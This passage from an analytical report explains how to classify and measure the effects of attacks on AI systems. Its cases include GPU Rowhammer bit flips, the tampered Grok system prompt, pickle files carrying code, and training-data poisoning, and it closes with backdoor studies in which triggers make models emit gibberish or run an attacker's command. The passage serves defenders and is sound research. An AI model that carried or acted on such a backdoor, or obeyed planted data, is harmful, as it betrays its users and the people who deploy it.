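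The main problem with objectives is that they describe what the attacker intended, which an investigator starting from a model's wrong answer may never learn. An attacker can also fail, or cause an effect they did not plan. Objectives are therefore more useful for planning tests than for recording incidents. An incident record should name the method and describe the observed effect separately, which is close to what Japan AISI does.

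### The Japan AI Safety Institute's tables

Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (April 2026) links 12 types of attack to 15 "impacts", most of which are effects. Six are leaks of the model, its training data, its inputs, its outputs, the application's own information (such as a system prompt), or reference material the system looks up. The other nine are model malfunction, misleading explanations, bypassed safeguards, system compromise, corrupted internal data, wasted computation, task abandonment, unintended refusal, and failed unlearning.

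Each link comes with the capability that the attacker needs and the kinds of system in the studies behind it. These are some of the links, in plainer words:

| Attack type | Effect | What the attacker needs | Systems studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Model malfunction | A way to add training data | Image models, language models, linear regression, image generators |
| Data poisoning | Failure of unlearning: the developer cannot properly delete chosen training examples from the model | A way to add training data | Image models |
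| Model poisoning | Computational waste | A way to alter the model | Image models |
| Evasion | Misleading explanation of an output | Many queries | Image models |
| Prompt injection | Unintended refusal | A way to add text to material the model reads | Language models |
| Knowledge poisoning | Model malfunction | The same, and in one study many queries as well | Language models |
| Side-channel attack | Model malfunction | Access to the memory that holds the model, and in one study many queries as well | Image and language models |

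Knowledge poisoning means planting false or misleading material in a data store that the model consults. It is new as a separate type, and the false returns page is a better example of it than of prompt injection.

Japan AISI's *Updates on “Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems”* explains that the links should help people develop risk and attack scenarios. They suit that purpose well. For example, a red team that knows outsiders can add text to the documents its chatbot reads can look up that capability and find three effects to test for: model malfunction, system compromise and unintended refusal.

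The first edition, Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2025), had 11 attack types and 11 effects. For the second edition, the institute reviewed papers from four security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them. In the counts below, each combination of attack type and effect is one link, however many papers support it.

| | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack types | 11 | 12 |
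| Effects | 11 | 15 |
| Links between them | 22 | 34 |
| Links as a share of all possible combinations | 18% | 19% |
| Attack types linked to model malfunction | 3 | 6 |
| Effects linked to prompt injection | 6 | 9 |

The four new effects are leaked outputs, task abandonment, unintended refusal and failure of unlearning. The institute counts two new attacks, but the total rises by only one because one of them, data reconstruction, is a subtype of an existing attack.

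Some of the extra links come from broader categories, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous attacks became in a year. The first edition listed two effects for Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory chips. The second edition replaces Rowhammer with side-channel attacks, which also include spying on a processor's cache, and lists five effects.

An empty cell in these tables doesn't show that an attack is harmless either. In March 2025, Japan AISI did not link model poisoning to model malfunction. That same month, Vassilev and colleagues listed model poisoning as a way to violate integrity and cited existing research on it. Japan AISI added the link a year later.

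The two organisations also classify some effects differently. For example, data poisoning can spoil the predictions of linear regression, a simple method for predicting numbers. NIST puts this under availability, presumably because a model that is wrong about everything is no longer usable. Japan AISI puts it under integrity, as a model malfunction. An analyst merging records from the two schemes should therefore compare the descriptions of what happened, since the top-level categories will not match.

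### What "model malfunction" covers

Six of Japan AISI's 12 attack types lead to model malfunction: model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, prompt injection, side-channel attacks and knowledge poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues define model malfunction as a change or decline in a model's behaviour that results in incorrect, misleading or degraded outputs. The studies supporting these links cover image recognition, speech recognition, weather forecasting, software that matches conference papers to reviewers, and chatbots that repeat an attacker's opinions after reading planted documents.

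The label "malfunction" is too broad to help a defender much. If a classifier misreads an altered image, the defender needs to work on the model or the software that screens its inputs. But if a chatbot repeats false information from a page, "malfunction" is misleading, because a new model would give customers the same wrong answer.

The evidence behind the label also varies a great deal. In the first edition, the only source for data poisoning that makes a language model malfunction is a magazine article by Oscar Schwartz about Microsoft's racist chatbot of 2016. The case illustrates the effect well but gives no rate to compare with laboratory results. Japan AISI's tables mark case reports and laboratory results in the same way.

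A more useful description of an effect has five parts:

- **Behaviour:** what the model does, in terms specific enough for two people to classify the same output in the same way.
- **Triggering condition:** the inputs or circumstances in which the model does it.
- **Baseline:** how often the model does it without the attack.
- **Size:** how much the attack changes that frequency.
- **Duration:** how long the effect lasts, and what ends it.

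Japan AISI would label both of the following cases model malfunction. The figures for the returns page and the image classifier are invented, and those for the returns page are repeated from the earlier example.

| | Edited returns page | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | States the wrong refund period | Names the wrong object |
| Triggering condition | A customer asks about refunds | The attacker has altered the image |
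| Baseline | 2 wrong answers in 100 | 10 wrong labels in 100 |
| Size | 93 more wrong answers per 100 | 63 more wrong labels per 100 |
| Duration | Until staff correct the page | Only while the model processes an altered image |

The duration is easy to get wrong. If the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on old conversations, the false refund period could enter the weights and remain there after the shop corrects the page. The shop should therefore repeat the test after fixing the page and again after the next round of fine-tuning.

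### Measuring the size of an effect

For any behaviour that either happens or doesn't, the size of the effect is a subtraction:

effect = rate under attack − baseline rate

The result is in percentage points. For the shop, it is 95% − 2%, or 93 points. A ratio can give a very different impression. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is fivefold but only 0.4 points, so a report should give both rates so that readers can calculate either.

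MLCommons, an association that develops tests for AI systems, uses the same formula in a published benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the benchmark's "Resilience Gap" as the share of safe responses on an ordinary safety test minus the share when testers add jailbreaks to the same test. Since every response counts as either safe or unsafe, the gap equals the rise in unsafe responses. If 90% of a model's responses are safe normally and 60% are safe under attack, unsafe responses have risen from 10% to 40%, and the gap is 30 percentage points.

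MLCommons reports that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary test. Having the ordinary test as a baseline makes the results under attack much easier to interpret. A model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of jailbreak prompts might have given unsafe answers to 35% of the same requests without the jailbreaks, in which case the jailbreaks added little.

The Resilience Gap measures only one behaviour. The benchmark credits a system whenever it avoids an unsafe response, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. If an attack made a chatbot refuse legitimate questions, the gap would stay at zero or become negative. Measuring unintended refusal requires a separate test with harmless questions that the model should answer.

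Goel and colleagues use the same automated judges to decide whether responses are safe in both halves of the comparison. To see why, suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and misses 10% of unsafe ones. If the true rates of unsafe responses were 2% and 95%, it would report about 6.7% and 85.8%. The measured effect would be 79 points instead of 93, which is too low but still clearly large.

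Suppose the tester uses a perfect judge for the baseline and this flawed one for the attack, and the attack has no effect. The true rate is 2% both times, but the flawed judge gives a rate of 6.7%, so the tester records an effect of 4.7 points that doesn't exist. A tester who upgrades the judge should therefore run the baseline again.

Some effects need a different unit or a different baseline. For computational waste, the tester can subtract the average response time or energy use without the attack from the average with it. Membership inference may leave the model's behaviour unchanged and affect only what the attacker knows. If half the records in a test come from the training data, random guessing will be right 50% of the time. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has gained 10 percentage points over this baseline.

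### Attack success rate

Many studies report an attack success rate instead of an effect. This is the share of attempts that produce a result defined in advance:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The formula has no baseline, which matters little if the result almost never happens without an attack. An email assistant doesn't normally forward private messages to a stranger's address, so if an attack makes it do so in 30 of 100 attempts, the success rate and the effect are both about 30%. A baseline matters more for wrong answers, refusals and slow responses, because every system produces some of them without being attacked.

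The choice of denominator can also change the figure. In the image example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly. After the attacker alters all 100, the classifier gets 63 of those 90 wrong, and it still gets the other 10 wrong. From this one experiment, a researcher could report any of three figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all images | 73 ÷ 100 | 73% |
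| Success rate over images the model first got right | 63 ÷ 90 | 70% |
| Effect | 73% − 10% | 63 points |

All three are correct, but the success rate over all images credits the attacker with ten errors that the classifier was already making.

An attack's reported success rate depends on what the study counts as an attempt. If each try has a 5% chance of success, and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One study might therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model, if the second counts 20 tries as one attempt. A defender needs to know both the success rate per try and how many tries the system allows before it blocks someone.

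Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain language models reveal private information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but may attribute an address to the wrong person. A misattributed address would still be a success for an attacker collecting addresses for spam, but not for one trying to contact a particular person.

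These differences make it risky to rank attacks by their reported success rates. Defences have a related problem. Vassilev and colleagues write that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes results from different papers "routinely incomparable".

### When the trigger is rare

An effect can be very large under one condition and almost invisible on average. Suppose a company's chatbot gives bad answers to 2% of ordinary requests. An attacker has planted a backdoor that raises the rate to 95% whenever a request contains a certain trigger, and 0.1% of requests contain it. The average rate of bad answers is then:

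(99.9% × 2%) + (0.1% × 95%) = 2.093%

The overall rate rises only from 2% to about 2.1%, although it rises by 93 percentage points on requests that meet the triggering condition. If other requests are unaffected, the average effect is the effect on the triggering requests multiplied by their share of all requests, which here is 93 × 0.001, or 0.093 percentage points.

About 1,000 in a million requests contain the trigger. The chatbot answers 950 of them badly instead of the usual 20, so the total number of bad answers rises from 20,000 to 20,930. Someone who watched only the total would probably not notice. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, the company would expect about 209 bad answers instead of 200. Chance alone often causes a bigger difference, which is one reason to report confidence intervals.

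The company should record both figures. The 93-point figure measures the backdoor's effect when somebody uses it, while the 0.093-point figure measures its average effect on the service so far. The average is less stable because the attacker may be able to choose how often the trigger appears. If the trigger's share of requests rose from 0.1% to 10%, the average rate of bad answers would rise to 11.3% without any further change to the model.

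The same calculation works for conditions that aren't hidden. If 5% of the shop's customers ask about refunds, the false returns page raises the overall rate of wrong answers by 4.65 percentage points. A test of only refund questions would show an increase of 93 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing which questions the tester asked.

### Where both schemes begin

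NIST and Japan AISI both leave conventional intrusions out of scope. NIST treats attacks on the platforms that run AI systems as a matter for traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Japan AISI assumes that operators already take conventional security measures. It gives the example of a thief who exploits a flaw in a network device to steal a model. The theft doesn't interfere with the model's training, inputs or outputs, so it is not in the tables.

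This is a reasonable way to keep the schemes manageable, but it means they start partway through many attacks. A capability such as "training data injection" appears as an assumption, with no account of how the attacker obtained it. The tables also treat intrusion unevenly. They list system compromise as one of the 15 effects, with a footnote warning that it can lead to any kind of attack, including conventional ones, but they don't include conventional intrusion among the 12 causes.

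In the shop's case, Japan AISI's knowledge poisoning category covers the edit to the returns page and the wrong answers that follow. Neither scheme has an entry for the staff login the intruder used, although ATLAS and ATT&CK both have a code for it. If the shop corrects the page but leaves the login active, the intruder can change the refund period again.

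## Tracing a conventional intrusion to a change in outputs

An intruder with a stolen staff password might make a chatbot give wrong answers or copy a customer list without affecting the chatbot. The login has the same ATT&CK code in both cases. To connect the login to the chatbot's answers, an analyst has to find out which parts of the AI system the account could reach.

### The component procedure

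The analyst can do this in three steps:

1. Identify the components that the technique exposes.
2. For each component, ask whether the attacker can read it, change it or run it.
3. List the effects that published work has shown for that component and that kind of access.

Read access lets an attacker copy information without changing the model's answers. Write access can let an attacker alter the answers that other people get. Permission to run a component lets an attacker make it do its normal job, for example by sending the model questions, calling a tool or using the processors. This can cost money, slow the service down or trigger an action without changing the component.

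Suppose the shop rents its model from a supplier and the stolen password belongs to someone in customer service. The analyst's notes might look like this:

| Component | What the account can do | Effect to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Returns page | Read and change | Wrong answers about refunds |
| System prompt | Read | None on the answers, but the intruder learns the instructions |
| Order lookup tool | Run | Disclosure of customers' orders |
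| Weights | Nothing, because the supplier holds them | None |

The first step usually takes the longest, because the components are rarely in one place. The shop's documents may be in its website software and the system prompt in a code repository, while another company may hold the chat logs. Listing who can access each component is much easier before an incident than during one. If the intruder finds a second password in somebody's email, the analyst has to repeat the steps for that account.

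The result is a list of what the intruder could have done, so investigators need other evidence, such as access logs or last week's copy of the returns page, to find out what actually happened.

Marking how well each link is supported also helps. A link is observed if someone has reported it from a deployed system, demonstrated if researchers have produced it in a test, and inferred if it follows from how the system works but has no reported case. An inferred link can still be very likely. These marks apply to one link at a time, unlike MITRE's maturity labels.

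### Five familiar techniques

The table applies the procedure to five kinds of attack in ATT&CK. It marks the step from technique to component separately from the step from component to effect, because the evidence for the two steps is often very different.

| ATT&CK technique | Component and access | Effect | Technique to component | Component to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (stolen accounts) | System prompt, change | Unwanted topic in unrelated answers | Inferred | Observed, in Grok |
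| Valid Accounts | Retrieved documents, change | False answers | Inferred | Demonstrated |
| Supply Chain Compromise | Weights, change | False answers about chosen facts | Demonstrated, by PoisonGPT | Demonstrated, by PoisonGPT |
| Supply Chain Compromise | Host computer, run code | None necessarily | Demonstrated | No effect to support |
| Data Manipulation | Training data, change | Errors in the next model trained on the data | Inferred | Demonstrated |
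| Resource Hijacking | Processors, run | Slower answers for other users | Observed on conventional servers | Inferred |
| Denial of service | Web servers, run | Slow or missing answers | Observed on conventional servers | Inferred, with little doubt |
| Denial of service | Document store, run until it stops responding | Answers that ignore the documents | Inferred | Inferred |

Valid Accounts could have appeared in several more rows, since an attacker may be able to reach almost any component through an account. The effect of a stolen account is therefore hard to predict from the technique's code and much easier to predict from the account's permissions.

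Resource hijacking means using a victim's computers or online services for the attacker's own purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency. It affects a chatbot's users only if the chatbot runs on the same processors as the attacker's work. Someone who uses a stolen key to query a paid model adds to the key owner's bill, but other customers get the same answers as before.

The last row is easy to overlook. If a flood of requests makes the shop's document store unreachable, the chatbot may keep running and answer refund questions from what it learned in training. Customers would then get wrong answers, and an analyst who had classified the attack as an availability problem might not look for them. The shop can check for this by switching off the store in a test copy and asking the chatbot the usual 100 refund questions.

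### Memory faults that change stored weights

An attacker can also alter a model without access to its files. One such attack, Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. Reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb a neighbouring row and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers had studied Rowhammer for years on ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

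The tests covered three NVIDIA cards: an RTX A6000 in a workstation, an A100 in the cloud and an RTX 3080 in a laptop. Four memory banks, which are sections of a memory chip, were tested on each card. The A6000 had eight bit flips and the other two had none. All three cards had error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a single flipped bit.

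They then used four of the flips against five well-known image classifiers, all with weights stored as 16-bit numbers. For each flip they made 50 attempts per model, so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. These are the results for one of the two most damaging flips:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
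| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.56 |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.14 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.18 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.12 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88 |

Changing one bit reduced the models' accuracy to no better than random guessing, which would be right about 0.1% of the time on a test with 1,000 possible labels.

Which bit changes makes an enormous difference. A 16-bit weight consists of a sign, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *m*, and its size is normally

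2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

Turning the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, far larger than the numbers around it. The two damaging flips hit this bit. The other two hit the fraction, where they could change a weight by at most about 6%, and the models' accuracy barely changed. ResNet50's went from 80.26% to 80.24%.

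The table reports the worst of 50 attempts, so it shows more damage than a typical single attempt would cause. But large losses didn't require 50 attempts. With one of the damaging flips, the five models lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. Lin and colleagues found no flip in the equivalent position for 32-bit weights, though they expected that a longer search would find one.

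The attacker also has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and both sets of data have to be in the same memory bank. This can happen on cloud services where users take turns on a GPU, but not on those that divide the memory between users or give each customer a whole GPU. The study showed, on one type of card with ECC off, that a memory fault can make an image classifier useless. The same effect on a language model, such as the shop's chatbot, is an inference from that result.

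The flip changes the copy of the weights in the GPU's memory, so an investigator who compares the file on disk with the original should find no difference. Reloading the model should restore its accuracy until the attacker repeats the attack.

At the time, switching on ECC stopped the attack. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the card's memory. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a later attack from the University of Toronto that gets past ECC. It works on four NVIDIA workstation cards, including the A6000, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and gives an ordinary program full control of the computer.

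An attacker with full control of the machine could replace the weights, the system prompt or anything else on it, but taking control doesn't in itself change the model's answers. An earlier attack, GPUBreach, also used Rowhammer bit flips to gain control, by altering the tables a GPU uses to keep track of its memory. Rowhammer can ruin a model's accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on which part of the memory the attacker hits.

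### An unauthorised change to a system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When one user tried to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, in a reply quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

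xAI gave its explanation late the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the company blamed an unauthorised modification to the Grok bot's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning. The new text told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its usual review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and said it had reversed it.

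The affected component was the system prompt, which someone had access to edit. Because the system prompt comes before every conversation, one edit could affect answers to questions about baseball. According to xAI, nobody changed the weights, so reverting the edit was enough to remove its effect.

How the change began is much less clear. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes it to an xAI employee. The part of the company's statement that VentureBeat reprinted mentions a modification but not who made it. VentureBeat called the explanation "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details. If an employee used their own login, ATT&CK's code for stolen accounts would be wrong. An analyst could reasonably record the last two links as observed and leave the technique blank.

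The size of the effect is also unknown. None of these accounts gives the share of Grok's replies that went off topic, and outsiders can no longer count them because many were later deleted. xAI gave the starting time in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May, so the stated time could be an hour off when compared with server logs.

xAI promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as IT-Online reported, so that the public could see and comment on each change. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Publishing the prompts is useful, but only if the published text is the one the system is running. An intruder who can edit the live prompt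 has no reason to update the public copy.

The South Africa episode was the second of its kind in a few months. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. In July, two months after the South Africa episode, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed a directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. If he is right, even an authorized change to a prompt can have effects that nobody intended, so authorization does not replace testing the new version.

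### Malicious code in model files

Some model file formats can hold code as well as the model's numbers. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving data, which can run code while a program is opening the file. Python's documentation warns users not to open pickle files they don't trust. Someone who opens a downloaded model in this format may give an attacker control of their computer before the model produces any output.

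The weights in such a file can be an exact copy of the original, in which case the model will give the same answers as a clean one and pass every accuracy test. Under the procedure, the exposed component is the host computer and the access is the ability to run code on it. MITRE classifies the result as Machine Compromise.

The analyst should then repeat the procedure, starting from the host. If the program that opened the file could also edit the system prompt, the attacker could have edited the prompt. If the program could read the chat logs, the attacker could have copied them. These further effects are only inferences until a log or a changed file confirms them.

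The PoisonGPT model, by contrast, was altered to give false facts without any malicious code. A malware scanner would have passed the file, but a test with the right questions would have revealed the change. A company that downloads models therefore needs both checks. Formats that store only numbers remove pickle's risk of running malicious code, but they don't protect against altered weights.

A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal either kind of tampering if the attacker changed the file after the developer published it. It doesn't help if the attacker published the file, because the checksum will match the malicious contents.

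### A case with no attacker

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail for an AI company.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fix | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September | 30 days |
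| A wrong setting made the model produce unlikely words or characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |

The component in each case was the software that runs the model and delivers its answers. This software controls which server handles a request and how the model picks each word, so a fault there can change the answers even when the weights, the prompt and the question are all correct. In one case, users who wrote in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply. The software is easy to leave off a list of components because it contains no data and no instructions to the model.

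Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints apart from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month, roughly three weeks after the first fault began. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after that fault began. Anthropic was still rolling out one of the fixes on Amazon's cloud service at that point.

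The first fault was hard to see because it was rare, initially affecting about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests between servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Suppose, for illustration, that a misdirected request was 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer. The overall rate of bad answers would have risen by 0.16 percentage points at first (20 × 0.008) and by 3.2 points in the worst hour (20 × 0.16).

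Individual users could be affected much more than these averages suggest. Once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up questions there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misdirected message. Other customers saw nothing wrong, so the reports were confusing and sometimes contradictory.

Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limiting access to conversations often kept engineers from seeing the answers users were complaining about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change, which had looked routine.

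The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024, Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem, which unintentionally hid the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, so the link between the bug and bad answers is only inferred for that model.

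Grok's users could see without statistical analysis that a question about baseball had produced an answer about South Africa. A small decline in quality is much harder to notice, and an attacker who could alter the same serving software might cause one deliberately. Anthropic's account describes no such attack, so this possibility is an inference. But the case gives defenders a realistic idea of how long a subtle change can last, even when a company has full access to its own systems and many users are reporting problems.

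Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and by running quality checks continuously on the live system. The second measure matters more for security. A test on a separate copy of the model would have missed the misdirected requests, because the fault was in how the live system assigned requests to servers.

### OWASP's list of software weaknesses

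An analyst who starts from a software flaw rather than an attacker's action might look for an existing link to AI in OWASP's AI Testing Guide. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage. The guide has 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Its Appendix E connects threats to AI systems with two public lists of software flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE runs, lists types of flaw, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists known flaws in particular products and gives each one a number.

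The idea is good, but at least one entry is wrong. The appendix lists CVE-2023-42793 as a flaw in Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. Debian's *CVE-2023-42793* record lists it as a flaw in TeamCity, a JetBrains product for building and testing software. In versions before 2023.05.4, an attacker could get past the login and run code on the TeamCity server.

The mistake leads an analyst to the wrong component. Airflow often handles training data, so a flaw in it would be a reason to check the data for poisoning. A TeamCity server assembles the application, so an intruder there might alter the program that calls the model, or the system prompt if the developers keep it with their code. Either change could affect the model's answers, but both links are inferred. A company that uses Airflow but not TeamCity would waste time looking for this flaw.

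The appendix also wrongly ties CVE-2022-36067 to FastAPI, a tool for building web services in Python. NVD's *CVE-2022-36067* (2022), the US government's record of the flaw, lists it as a flaw in vm2, a program for running untrusted JavaScript in isolation. The flaw could matter for an agent that runs JavaScript written by its model, since escaping the isolation might give an attacker control of the host computer.

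Even a correct CWE number may have little to do with a model's behaviour. The appendix cites *CWE-1204*, MITRE's entry for the generation of a weak initialization vector, a starting value used in encryption. A weak vector could let an attacker read protected data, such as stored conversations, but reading that data would not change the model's answers.

MITRE has a CWE category for ordinary flaws in AI products, called *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*. In its notes on a related category, MITRE advises asking whether a weakness is unique to AI or is a general software weakness that appears in an AI product. The TeamCity flaw is clearly general. Before using any entry in Appendix E, an analyst should look up its number in the official record, check that the organisation runs the affected product, and then examine the components the product can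 reach.

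## Measuring the effects of altered training data and model weights

False examples in training data are harder to trace than an intruder's edits to a shop's returns page, which the shop can see by reading the page. Training spreads the examples' influence across the model's weights, where nobody can read it. An investigator may still find the examples in the dataset, but to learn what effect they had, the investigator has to test the trained model and compare its answers with those of a model trained without them.

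### How altered examples change a model

During training, a program gives the model a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the text in the examples. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the weight update. A poisoned example counts toward the average gradient like any other, so the update makes its false text more likely.

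The rest of the data affects how much of that adjustment remains. If an attacker adds pages claiming that a vaccine is dangerous, the clean data probably contains many pages that contradict them. Clean data counteracts a backdoor less, because the trigger appears in little or no clean text, so few clean examples teach the model to respond to it differently.

An attacker can also alter the weights directly or supply a bad adapter, a small add-on that many developers train instead of changing the whole model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a matrix of original weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, multiplied by a scaling factor *s*:

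*W*′ = *W* + *s* × *B* × *A*

A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, has only one column and one row, or 10,000 numbers, but it can change all 25 million entries. A checksum of the original model file won't reveal a tampered adapter, so companies that use adapters have to check them separately.

### Four kinds of change

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance with backdoors, which leave its accuracy on clean inputs intact. Poisoning can also cause errors on one subject without any trigger, or change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the altered data, and each of these effects needs a different test.

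| Change | Test that reveals it | Result of an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | An ordinary accuracy test | Clearly worse |
| Targeted errors | Questions on the affected subject and on neighbouring ones | Often about the same |
| Backdoor | The same inputs with and without the trigger | About the same |
| Broad change of behaviour | Questions far from the training material, scored for several kinds of harmful behaviour | Possibly about the same |

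Researchers can easily test for a backdoor they planted because they know its trigger, but a company that downloads a model does not have this information. The success rates in published studies therefore measure how well a backdoor works once someone uses it, and give little indication of whether a defender would have found it.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier studies of poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models look relatively safe under that assumption, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch,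 with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data.

The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

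If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

The table gives the results for 250 documents in the standard runs, where each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (weight). The last column comes from charts that Anthropic published, so its figures are approximate.

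| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share of the data fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked at every model size. With 100 documents, it did not work reliably at any size. "Near-constant" is a fair description, although the smallest model reacted later and less strongly than the others. With 500 documents, the four sizes ended much closer together, with perplexity rises of about 355 to 460. Perplexity does not measure how often the attack succeeded, because an average rise of 240 could mean that every answer was garbled or that only some were.

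In the standard runs, larger models were also trained on more clean data. To separate the effects of size and data, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The 600-million-parameter model began producing the gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of text.

They got similar results with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also tried fine-tuning models on poisoned examples that taught them to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and the pattern was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

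The study planted only simple behaviours during pre-training, its largest model was small by 2026 standards, and it did not give the pre-trained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the dataset at all, which the experiment assumed had already happened.

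### A backdoor that survives to the finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. Their backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained three models from scratch, with the design of the open Qwen3 family, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three stages with clean data: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program scores the results.

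| Parameters | Attack success rate, stronger trigger | Attack success rate, weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

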